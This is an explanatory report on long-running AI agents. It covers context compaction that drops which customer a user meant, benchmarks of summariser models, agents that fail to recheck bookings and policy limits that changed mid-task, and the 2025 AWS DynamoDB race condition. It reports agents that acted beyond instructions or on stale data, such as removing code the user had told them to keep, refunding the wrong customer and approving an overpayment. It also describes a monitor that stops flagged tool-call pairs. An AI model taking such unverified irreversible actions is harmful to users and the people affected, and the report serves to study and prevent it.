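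Many runtimes compact long before the limit, because models tend to use a long context less accurately even when everything they need is in it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at as little as 5,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. A long task may therefore go through several compactions, each building on the previous summary.

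The original messages usually still exist. OpenClaw keeps them on disk, and the *Compaction* documentation for Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that compaction changes only what the model sees. But the model works from the summary, so the saved messages help only if the agent or runtime looks them up.

Summaries tend to lose exact details first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions among the details they drop in favour of the general picture. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), summarising models also tend to overemphasise whatever came up repeatedly, even if it doesn't matter for the next step. This can be a problem when a user identifies the right item only once.

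### "Refund her"

A shop manager is working through complaints with a support agent. Maria Keller, customer C-3108, received a broken lamp. Maria Kellner, customer C-3180, ordered the same lamp and has written nine messages asking where it is. The manager looks at the photo of the broken lamp and writes "refund her". The agent correctly takes this to mean Keller and starts reading the shop's long refund policy. The context fills up, and the runtime replaces the conversation with this summary:

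```
The manager is handling a complaint about a lamp order.
Next step: refund the customer.
```

Both sentences are true. The agent now has to work out who "the customer" is, so it searches for complaints about lamps, finds Kellner's recent messages at the top, and refunds C-3180. The payment system accepts the refund because Kellner has paid for a lamp and has not had a refund.

Keeping recent messages word for word doesn't necessarily help. If the runtime keeps "refund her" but summarises the message with the photo, the agent can't tell who "her" is.

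Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, explain why better reasoning can't repair this. Let $H_1$ be the conversation in which the manager meant Keller, $H_2$ one in which she meant Kellner, and $C(H)$ the summary of a conversation $H$. Both conversations can produce the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

A model that has only the summary receives the same input in both cases. If it picks Keller with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ after $H_1$ and $1-p$ after $H_2$. If the two conversations are equally likely, it is right half the time, however capable it is.

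*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the general problem as a game in which one side writes a message of limited length, then has to answer a question using only that message. This is hard because the writer doesn't know the question in advance. The refund is an easier case because the manager has already said what she wants. There is also enough space, since 14 bits can identify one customer among 10,000.

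### Edits, entities and instructions that changed

Chen, Pan and colleagues documented such losses in agents that fix bugs and do research on the web. In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from `a.py` and leave the calls in `b.py` alone. After it finished with `a.py`, the runtime compacted its context. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere, so the agent also removed the calls in `b.py`, and the tests failed.

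In a research task, the agent was looking for a publication about sideshow performers and had identified one of them, who was 18 inches tall, as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, which nothing in the context supported, and the agent searched for the wrong man from then on. In a third case, the agent had three candidate answers, and the summary left out the correct one. About 90% of the failures in their tests were omissions like this one.

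Summaries also contain instructions. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries, 21 of which call for decisions or next steps. The summarising model has to infer these, and the agent can't tell the inferences from facts that came from a tool. One system, Hermes, puts a notice above every summary telling the agent to treat it as background, not instructions.

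Min and Chen ran OpenClaw's summarising method on 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each, and 44 runs failed. They excluded nine because the task's reference solution was inconsistent with its data. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and contained no evidence for the other 22.

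In 15 of the runs, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to sending the movie list to the friend, Leslie, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones Leslie hadn't asked for.

The 35 runs came from only 10 task scenarios. Also, when an agent follows a bad entry and fails, that doesn't prove the entry alone caused the failure. In another task, the same misleading entry appeared in all three runs, and one still succeeded.

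The summaries recorded identifiers well. Min and Chen's method found no source for 3.4% of the 14,444 entries listing exact identifiers, compared with 67.7% of the open to-do items and 86.1% of the pending user requests. About nine in ten of the entries without a source were still correct. But a summary can list both C-3108 and C-3180 accurately and include "refund the customer" without recording which customer was meant.

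Agents can also lose track of whether they have already acted. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions agents chose at the same point in a task when they had a summary and when they had the full history. Agents with a summary were more likely to keep acting when nothing was left to do. An agent that had already issued a refund could therefore issue it again.

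### Twelve models as summarisers

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different models write summaries. The researchers took 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved three times out of three without compaction. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had left.

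On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), Kimi K3 (62.0%) and GPT-5.6-Sol (59.5%). It did worst with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). The test is harsher than much ordinary use, because an agent that has to look something up again may run out of actions.

The researchers labelled the errors in the summaries behind failed runs, and a summary could have several:

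| Error | What it covers | Share of runs that ended early with a failure | Share of runs that ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact, piece of evidence or identifier is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | An open guess appears as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
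| Progress or state loss | The account of what is done or still to do is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target, restriction or success criterion has changed or gone | 25.4% | 24.3% |

Critical omissions, which include lost identifiers and other missing facts, affected about half of the failed runs, so lost identifiers affected at most that share. Constraint or goal distortion, which includes changed targets, affected about a quarter. These rates combine all twelve models, so they don't show which model loses identifiers most often.

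In one programming task, the agent had found a helper function it needed for a repair before compaction. Four of the twelve summaries left out the function's name, and the agent failed with all four, spending about half of its eight remaining actions finding the function again. It succeeded with four of the eight summaries that named the function.

The loss matters less when the agent can find the information elsewhere. In programming tasks, the files contained the work done so far, and the agent solved 58% to 72% of tasks without a summary. In web research, where findings existed only in the conversation, it solved 7% to 27% without a summary and 35% to 53% with one. The manager's choice of customer also exists only in the conversation, unless the runtime stores it elsewhere.

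### Checking the summary before using it

Normally the agent waits while a model writes the summary. Slipstream, a system from Chen, Pan and colleagues, lets the agent continue with its full context meanwhile. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge, another language model call, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, Slipstream repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

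In the refund example, the agent might open C-3108's order while the summary is being written. The judge would detect that this step depends on C-3108 and that the summary doesn't mention it. A check for contradictions between the summary and the history would miss the omission, because "refund the customer" doesn't contradict the history.

Slipstream raised the success rate in all twelve combinations of model, task type and compaction threshold, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. When the agent ran in parallel without the judge, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check. The models were fairly small, and the success rate on coding tasks was only 29% to 41% with Slipstream.

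The judge can protect only what the agent uses within those few steps. In coding tasks, 88% of compaction errors first showed up within three steps. But if the refund has to wait until the next day for approval, the steps the judge reviews may not involve the customer at all.

Min and Chen instead remove doubtful entries. A separate model estimates the probability that each entry's content came from a tool result or the previous summary, and the runtime deletes entries with a probability below 0.5. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 points across four settings. The largest gain was from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% without compaction. When the summarising model judged its own entries, results were worse than without any deletion in three of the four settings.

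This method suits instructions that the summariser made up, but deleting entries can't restore a missing name. It could make the refund case worse, because a user's message doesn't count as a source. In the tests, the method removed at least 87% of the entries about pending user requests. Deleting a paraphrase of the user's request was usually harmless there, because the user gave a single instruction that stayed in the context. In a longer conversation, the method might also remove a correct entry such as "refund Maria Keller, C-3108". Min and Chen write that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in such conversations, which they have not tested.

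### A record of resolved targets

The runtime can also store the target outside the summary. When the agent works out whom "her" refers to, it calls a tool that saves an entry like this:

```
said      "refund her" (message 41)
target    customer C-3108, Maria Keller, broken lamp
action    refund, not yet sent
```

After each compaction, ordinary code copies the entry into the new context unchanged. The customer number comes straight from the search result, so the model never has to type it. Once the refund goes through, the runtime changes "not yet sent" to "sent", which also guards against a second payment.

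The model still has to choose the right customer when it saves the entry, but it can see the photo at that point. The record also doesn't show whether the refund is still justified when the agent sends it.

The closest evidence comes from safety rules, such as a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, ran Claude Code's summary prompt on instruction files from 20 agents. Only 53% of the safety rules survived one round of compaction, and 10% survived five. Their system sorts the contents by type, keeps rules word for word and condenses the rest. Ordinary code then checks for missing rules and either restores them or marks the result as unsafe. With this system, 96% of the rules remained after five rounds.

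Sorting is the weak point, because the system summarises any rule it doesn't recognise as a rule. Targets are easier for a runtime to handle if it requires a target entry before any refund, because it can then detect a missing entry.

Some agents already have a looser version of this. OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to files before compaction. openskynet's *Compaction*, a version of the same documentation from a related project, says that summaries preserve identifiers by default. Both help, but a note can be as vague as a summary, and a list of identifiers doesn't show which one belongs to "her".

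The entry should also make clear that the question is settled. In one CompAct-Bench task, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors instead of the required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch. Four of them either recorded the article as ruled out or didn't suggest checking it again, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left the question open, and the agent used up all 39 remaining actions with five of those.

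### Copying long identifiers

A model that has to reproduce the identifier itself may get it wrong. tianpan.co's *the account number your llm could not actually copy* (2026), an engineer's blog post, gives a plausible explanation. Models predict likely text, and a random identifier has no likely continuation. The post cites 24 tokens for a UUID, a common type of long random identifier, compared with about 1.25 for an English word. It also warns that the model may substitute a similar identifier that appears nearby.

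Other work has measured copying errors, though in different settings. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models reliably copied 100 high-precision numbers into a program, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake. *Render Before Reading* (2026) had models transcribe pages shown as images. Many errors were in long runs of digits, where models swapped digits, miscounted zeros or repeated part of the number. Copying one identifier from text is much easier than either task, so these results don't show how often an agent would get a customer number wrong.

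Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Claude made fewer errors in retrieval tasks when tools replaced random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers starting at 0. These labels are easier to copy, but the runtime has to translate each one into the full identifier and never assign it to a different item during the task.

A runtime can also reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in a tool result. This catches most copying errors in long random strings, but not a swap between C-3108 and C-3180, because both appeared in the search. Requiring a second detail, such as the customer's name, would catch that swap.

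### Would a larger context window solve this?

The runtime doesn't need to compact a conversation that fits in the context. In three of Min and Chen's four settings, agents were more reliable with their full history than with OpenClaw's summaries. In the fourth, they solved 72.6% of tasks in all three attempts with the full history and 74.7% with the summaries. But the histories were short, averaging at most about 14,000 tokens, so the tests don't show how agents would do with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

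Larger windows postpone compaction, but long tasks can still fill them. Chai and colleagues cite test tasks with histories of up to several million tokens, while their example model can read 256,000. Longer summaries lose less but take up more of the window. An uncompacted context still contains both Marias, along with old tool results that may no longer be true, as Liu and colleagues showed with changing files.

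KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, stores the model's already processed history in ordinary memory and on disk, and retrieves the parts that seem relevant at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, it raised the success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%.

An agent can also search the saved conversation as text, which would settle the refund case if the search returned enough of the conversation. A search for "refund" finds "refund her", but the agent also needs the previous message, which has the photo. A search for "Maria" or "lamp" would mostly return Kellner's messages. Chen, Pan and colleagues note that this kind of retrieval can be unreliable when the stored passages resemble each other, as they do here.

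### When to ask the user again

If the saved conversation doesn't show which customer the manager meant, the agent should ask. Guessing between two equally likely customers sends a 120-dollar refund to the wrong person half the time, and the manager can answer in a few seconds.

The model may not notice that it needs to ask, because "refund the customer" sounds as if there were only one. The runtime is better placed to decide whether to ask. It can block a refund, deletion or payment if the target has no entry in the record, and have the agent search the conversation or ask the user. A guess does little harm if the action is easy to undo, such as opening a customer's page.

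The question has to include the details that tell the candidates apart. If the agent asks "Shall I refund the customer?", the manager will say yes, thinking of Keller, and Kellner may still get the money. If it asks "Refund Maria Keller (C-3108) for the broken lamp, or Maria Kellner (C-3180), whose lamp is late?", she can prevent the mistake. The runtime should then save her answer in the record, so the agent doesn't have to ask again after the next compaction.

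## Appointments and policies that change during a task: do agents check again?

Even if an agent has recorded which patient or claim the user meant, the facts about it can change during the task. A clinic can move a session to another building while the agent fills in the booking form, and an insurer can change a policy while the agent works through a claim. An agent would usually notice the change if it checked again just before its last step. Two experiments with office tasks offer evidence on whether developers can rely on agents to do so.

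### Where office tasks leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong built a set of tests called TOCTOU-Bench in August 2025. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles bank payments, workplace chat, travel bookings, email and calendars. They removed the tests of hostile instructions and the tasks that need only one tool call, which left 66. For each task, they checked by hand whether an early call in the correct sequence reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. They found this in 56 of the 66 tasks.

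The label marks a place where a change could cause an error. Lilienthal and Hong counted and timed these gaps but didn't change any data during them, so the count doesn't show how often an agent would do damage. They then tested three defences using GPT-4o, now an old model.

In prompt rewriting, a model rewords the user's request before the agent sees it, so that the request avoids "check first, then act" and asks for fresh data immediately before the action. The number of plans with a possible gap fell only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice. For example, an agent asked to read a bill and pay it has to read the bill first, however the request is worded.

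GPT-4o classified every ordered pair of tools, based on their descriptions, by whether calling one after the other could leave a gap in which the information might change. A monitor then followed the agent's calls and could stop it before it completed a flagged pair. The monitor caught 25% of the hand-labelled cases in the correct sequences, and 14% in the plans the agent made. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the misses to a lack of context, since a tool's description doesn't show what a particular call is for. Reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky if the email offers a free slot, but harmless if it is a birthday greeting.

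Tool fusing combines two calls into one tool that runs both without going back to the model. In the chat environment, it cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. It works when ordinary code can pass the first result to the second call, such as fetching a channel's member list and messaging everyone on it. It doesn't help when the model has to read the first result to decide what to do, for example, to approve a claim only if a doctor's letter supports it. A change can still happen in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

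The headline result is that, with all three defences in use, the share of runs whose sequence of calls contained a possible gap fell from 12% to 8%. These figures don't measure how many runs went wrong. If they cover all 66 tasks, about eight runs with a possible gap became about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which found a gap in 55 of 66 plans, or 83%. Perhaps it counts only the gaps that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight. In that case, the headline figure leaves out most of the gaps.

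### A change that waits until the agent has looked

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed the data during the task, which is difficult to do properly. If a clinic moves a session before the agent opens the page, the agent sees only the new location and succeeds without checking again. If the clinic moves it after the agent has booked, no agent could succeed. Changing the data at a fixed time would produce some runs of each kind, because agents work at different speeds.

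EnvOS therefore ties the change to the agent's own requests:

1. The clinic's website shows the agent a page with the old location, and the test software records that the model received it.
2. When the agent then goes to the booking form, the server moves the session in its database while handling that request. It does this only once and announces nothing.
3. The agent can reopen the sessions page at any time and find the new location there.
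4. When the agent confirms a booking, the test software compares it with the location in the database at that moment.

A second task, with insurance claims, works the same way. The policy changed a median of 19.9 seconds after the agent last saw the old value, and the agent approved the claim a median of 75.6 seconds after the change. This gap is far longer than the 1.70 seconds between two neighbouring calls. Fusing neighbouring calls would not have closed it, because several steps separated reading the policy from approving the claim.

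Kadu and colleagues also check the test itself. Before testing any model, they run a scripted agent that reopens the page before booking, which must succeed to show that the task is solvable, and another that relies on what it read first, which must fail to show that the task catches the mistake. They give the grading software deliberately damaged records, such as one in which the change comes too early, to see whether it rejects them. After each run of a real model, the software checks that the run was valid before grading the agent, so an update that never happened can't count as the agent's failure.

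These precautions uncovered 11 defects during development. In one early batch, the change never occurred in 3 of 12 runs. In another case, the software had scored a usage-limit message as the model's decision. The checks still miss some damaged records. When an outside AI agent produced 39 of them, the software caught 25, accepted 12 as clean and reached no verdict on 2. Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the verdicts the outside agent expected.

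### Booking a vaccination

In the clinic task, the agent has to book a patient into a vaccination session on a given day. It finds the patient's email address in a mailbox, checks a calendar for clashes, looks up where the session takes place, selects that building in the form and confirms. Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 such bookings under each of three conditions, with at most 48 actions per attempt:

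| What the page shows before the agent confirms | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, and the current location | 15 of 16 |

With nothing extra, the agent booked the old building every time. With the reminder, it still booked the old building in 14 of 16 runs and followed the link in only one. When the page showed the current location, the agent never booked the old building, and its only failure was a run that ended without a booking.

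The agent's memory setup may have contributed. At each step, the model received only the current page, a list of its past actions and its own notes of up to 300 characters. After the agent left the sessions page, the old location remained only in those notes and in the form it had filled in. A note, like a line in a context summary, looks no different after it becomes outdated.

A reminder leaves the checking to the agent, which has no reason to doubt its note. When the page shows the current location, the agent sees it on the same page as a draft booking for a different building. Kadu and colleagues can't tell whether the agent responded to the contradiction, whether the location was harder to overlook, or whether it mattered that the agent no longer had to use actions to look it up. In an earlier version of the test, where the page showed the current record without any reminder, Opus 5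 succeeded in 10 of 10 bookings, compared with 0 of 10 without the record. Kadu and colleagues treat that result as preliminary because they later tightened the rules for scoring runs.

Warnings alone also fell short with changing web pages and files, as Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) suggests that showing the agent the current value matters less in some settings. In 65 tasks, the agent worked from outdated observations for two steps and later received either a full refresh or one with its content removed. Compared with no refresh, the full refresh raised the success rate by 13.85 percentage points and the empty one by 10.77. The gap between the two could be due to chance. An empty refresh may be enough when the agent can easily look again. That was harder in the clinic task, where the agent had to leave a form it had almost finished.

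### Approving a claim

In the insurance task, the agent has to approve the claim minus the deductible or the customer's policy limit, whichever is smaller. One claim came to 2,054.58 after the deductible. The limit was 1,925 when Claude Sonnet 5 read the policy but had fallen to 725 by the time it approved the claim. It approved 1,925, which was 1,200 too much.

Kadu and colleagues gave three models the same ten claims, with and without the current policy record on the page where the agent approves the amount:

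| Model | Nothing extra | Current policy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the extra display, Opus 5 reopened the policy after the change in all ten runs. Sonnet 5 reopened it in one run, the only run it got right.

The display helped more than the table shows. With it, Sonnet 5 approved the correct amount in all ten runs and failed once, for writing its final report in the wrong format. Gemini failed five runs by reaching the 40-action limit without approving anything, so it too stopped approving outdated amounts when the policy was in view.

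In three of the ten claims, the new limit was higher than the amount claimed, so the agents couldn't just copy the limit and had to subtract the deductible from the claim. Sonnet 5 got all three right when it saw the current policy.

### How firm these numbers are

Each booking or claim ran once under each condition, so the analysis compares the same case with and without the display. In the clinic, 13 bookings succeeded only when the page showed the current location, and none succeeded only with the reminder. If the two displays were equally good, each of these 13 differences would be a coin flip. The chance of all 13 falling the same way would be

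$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.00024$$

For Sonnet 5's claims, all eight differences favoured the display (p = 0.0078). For Gemini, all five did (p = 0.0625). The Gemini result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but no result could have met it with only five differences.

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one looks convincing by luck, so Kadu and colleagues also adjusted their results for twelve tests. Their method multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. The clinic result's adjusted p-value is 0.0029, which is still clearly statistically significant. Sonnet 5's p-value was the third smallest, so it is multiplied by 10 and becomes 0.078, which is not significant.

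That adjustment may be too strict. Kadu and colleagues chose the twelve tests only after they had the insurance results, and five of the twelve belong to runs that never started or never finished. Sonnet 5's figure would be 0.039 with only the seven completed tests. The improvement from one to nine is probably real, but it is based on ten claims.

The unfinished runs also limit the comparison between models. Sonnet 5's clinic runs stopped after 21 of 51, and a planned set with GPT-6 never began, so only Opus 5 has complete results for both tasks. All the results come from one simulated office. Because the researchers made a change in every run they compared, the results show how agents handle changes but not how often changes occur at a real clinic or insurer.

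### What better models can and can't be expected to do

The insurance results are the best argument for waiting for better models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 received the same instructions and claims, and Opus 5, the stronger model, checked the policy again every time.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement between generations of models. It tested agents on a simulated phone whose apps keep changing while the model thinks. In one group of tasks, the agent has to adapt to new information. For example, a user who is going to view a property with a friend wants the calendar updated if the friend suggests another time. GPT-4o, the model in TOCTOU-Bench, succeeded in 6.2% of these tasks, compared with 40.4% for GPT-5 and 42.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both with extended reasoning. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

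However, Gaia2's runtime adds notifications of important events, such as a new message, to the agent's context. The agent therefore sees the friend's reply without checking for it, and the user has already said what to do about it. The tasks measure how well agents react to changes they are notified of, which is easier than checking for unannounced ones.

The clinic results are the best argument against waiting. Opus 5 rechecked every policy in the insurance task, but in the clinic task it didn't recheck any location until the page prompted it. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The insurance instructions asked for the limit "as it stands when you approve" and warned that an approval is final. The clinic instructions mentioned only that the sessions page lists where each session takes place.

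The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 read the same sentence about the limit and reopened the policy once in ten runs. Rechecking may require both a capable model and an instruction that points to the right moment. This remains a guess, because Kadu and colleagues didn't vary the wording within one task. Adding "wherever the session takes place when you confirm" to the clinic instructions would be an easy test.

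If that guess is right, better models will help mostly when the user has already thought of the danger. But someone who asks for a vaccination appointment has no reason to mention that the building might change. In a small early trial of the clinic task, Claude Fable 5.1, a predecessor of Anthropic's current strongest model, failed in four of its five runs. In the early trials with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, the agent did not reopen the sessions page in any of the 24 runs that had a silent change and no extra display.

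Models can also have the new information and not use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that something they remember about a user is out of date. Models often retrieved the newer information but didn't act on it, and they accepted questions that assumed the old facts. The best model scored 55.2%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports that agents sometimes notice a problem but carry on with the same plan. So it probably matters where the current value appears, and the clinic page showed it at the last moment when the agent could still change the booking.

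More capable models may also take longer to think, which gives the data more time to change. GPT-5 with extended reasoning completed none of Gaia2's time-critical tasks, but it completed 34.4% when the simulation ignored its thinking time. Looking again also takes time, as Chen and Wang saw with the slow balloon.

### Choosing what to check again

An agent can't recheck everything it has read before every step. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, treat this as a budget problem, because each check uses up a step that the agent could have spent on the task. Their method, EnvProbe, gives every fact $i$ the agent relies on at step $t$ a score:

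$$\rho_i(t) = c_i + d_i(t) + s_i(t) + u_i(t)$$

Here $c_i$ is how important the fact is to the task, $d_i$ how closely the next action depends on it, $s_i$ how long ago the agent last checked it, and $u_i$ the model's reported uncertainty about it. Before each action, EnvProbe checks the fact with the highest score if that score is above a threshold and the agent has checks left. After a check, the agent revises its plan before going on.

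Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. Agents that used it had a more accurate picture of their surroundings than agents that never checked. They point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the agents complete more tasks, since checks take the place of other actions.

In the clinic task, the location would score high on $c_i$ and $d_i$, because a wrong building makes the booking useless and the confirmation depends directly on the location. It would score low on $u_i$, because the agent itself had read the location a minute or two earlier. An agent that rechecked only what it doubted would skip the one fact that had changed. Song and Cai make the general point that a model's stated uncertainty is a poor guide when the model is confident in a wrong belief.

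They distinguish two kinds of facts. Some, such as whether the agent has already completed a step, change mainly through the agent's own actions, and it can often work these out from its history. Others, such as a session's location or a policy limit, change independently of what the agent does, so its history contains few clues about them.

For routine work, the developer can decide in advance when to check again. Before any booking or payment, the runtime can refetch the few values the form depends on and put them next to the draft. This takes one or two requests and doesn't depend on the model to start the check. The runtime has to track where each value came from, which is simple for a clinic's booking form but difficult when the agent works through unfamiliar websites.

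Even after an agent sees the current value, that value can change again before the agent acts. EnvOS changes each value only once, so an agent that looks again after the change is safe for the rest of the run. In practice, the clinic could move the session again while the model reads the page and decides to confirm. In the early trials, a single call to Opus 5 took a median of 6.3 seconds. A conditional write that succeeds only if the session's location hasn't changed would keep the agent from confirming the old location. If the write were refused, the agent would have to work out whether the new building still suits the patient, and a better model should be better at that.

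## The AWS outage of October 2025: an outdated plan applied late

On the night of 19 October 2025, a program at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checked that it had the newest instructions, was delayed, and then applied them after another program had applied newer ones. Much of AWS's Northern Virginia region was disrupted until the next afternoon. The programs ran fixed code and used no language model, so engineers could later trace the error step by step.

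### One planner and three enactors

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many companies and other AWS services depend on. A program connects to it by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numeric address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and the right mix changes as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails.

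AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that keep these addresses current. A planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. An enactor applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three enactors do the same work independently in separate locations, so the failure of one doesn't stop the updates.

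DynamoDB has several names, or endpoints, in each region, and an enactor switches them to the new plan one after another. Before it starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

AWS gives each endpoint a lock so that enactors don't interfere with each other. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the lock in a conference talk, according to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript. The lock is itself a DNS record that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. In every update, the enactor deletes the lock record by specifying the exact contents it expects, then creates a new one and changes the endpoint. Route 53 carries out either all of these steps or none, so if another enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and the endpoint stays the same. In effect,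 each update is a conditional write that succeeds only if the enactor still holds the lock.

### How the old plan replaced the new one

An enactor that can't get the lock waits and tries again. That night, one of them failed several times in a row and fell far behind. AWS's summary mentioned only unusual delays, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* listed their cause as an open question. Howard later explained the cause in a talk.

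The table uses plan numbers that Howard made up for his talk. The last column adds a check that AWS didn't have, which compares the two plan numbers on every write.

| Step | What happened | With a check at each write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A takes plan 110 and confirms that it is the newest | The same |
| 2 | A keeps failing to get a lock, while the planner issues plans up to 145 | The same |
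| 3 | Enactor B switches the endpoints to plan 145 | The same, because 145 is newer |
| 4 | A gets the lock and switches the main endpoint to plan 110 | The write fails, because 110 is older than 145 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old | The clean-up deletes plan 110, which no endpoint uses |
| 6 | The main endpoint has no addresses left | The main endpoint still uses plan 145 |

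A's check was right in step 1 but out of date by step 4. The lock couldn't prevent the mistake, because A held it when it wrote. According to Howard, the team had accepted that an enactor might briefly bring back a slightly older plan, because the next update would correct it. They hadn't expected a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

A check in step 5 would also have helped. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, the main endpoint would have kept its outdated addresses until the next update, which is much less serious than having none.

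The next update should have repaired the endpoint, but a second fault prevented it. With every update, an enactor also saves a pointer to the previously active plan so that an operator can go back to it. The code couldn't handle a pointer to that plan because the plan no longer existed. Route 53 carries out all of an update or none of it, so the whole update failed, as did every later one, and engineers had to intervene.

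Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer were all there to make the system more reliable.

### Checking and writing in one step

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified model of the system and used a program to try every possible order of its steps. The program found a sequence in which the faster enactor applies plan 4, the slower one brings back plan 3, and the faster one's clean-up deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by combining the critical steps into a single operation that can't be interrupted.

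muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes the same thing in reverse. ChatGPT had translated Younas's model into another modelling language and treated an enactor's work as one uninterruptible step, so the error couldn't occur. It appeared once the blogger split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

AWS had no such model of its DNS system before the outage. When it built one afterwards, it found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the error. A model built at the design stage would therefore not have caught it.

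AWS could build the missing check the way it built its lock, by giving each endpoint a record that holds the number of its current plan. An enactor would read that number and stop if its own plan was older. Otherwise it would replace the record as the first step of its update. The update would fail if another enactor had changed the number in the meantime.

A rule that accepts only newer plans would also block an operator from deliberately restoring an old one. The operator would have to reissue the old plan's contents under a higher number.

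### The effects and the repair

At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the main endpoint lost its addresses, and programs could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB in the region. DNS returned an empty answer without an error. By 12:38 AM, engineers had identified the cause. Howard said his team spent 15 minutes sorting through hundreds of alarms, one of which directly indicated the cause. Many of their repair tools also relied on the enactors, which no longer worked.

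The random identifiers AWS used for its DNS records slowed the engineers down further. Such identifiers prevent mix-ups between records, but they are hard for a tired person to compare and don't show which of two records is older.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 AM. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 AM, because their systems had stored the empty answer and kept using it until it expired.

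Other services took longer to recover. New virtual servers were slow or impossible to start for much of the day, and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM. *Reliability lessons from the 2025 AWS DynamoDB outage*, a post by Gremlin, which sells reliability testing, puts the number of outage reports at over 17 million and lists Snapchat, Roblox and Venmo among the services affected.

AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide, which froze the DNS records. It could do this because it adds capacity weeks or months ahead of need. According to Howard, the team had a fix by 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October.

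### Leases and the paused worker

A program that crashes while holding a plain lock would keep everyone else out forever. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed permissions that expire after a set time, originally for computers that keep copies of shared files. The lock in AWS's DNS system has an expiry time, so it is a lease in this sense.

*Bodega* (2025) describes a lease as a promise for a limited time and explains that the clocks of the computer granting it and the computer holding it must run at nearly the same speed, though they needn't show the same time. If a lease lasts $t$ seconds and the clocks can drift apart by at most $\Delta$ seconds in that time, the holder should stop using it after $t - \Delta$ seconds, and the granter should wait $t + \Delta$ seconds before giving it to anyone else. With a lease of 30 seconds and a drift of at most 1 second, the holder stops after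 29 seconds and the granter waits 31.

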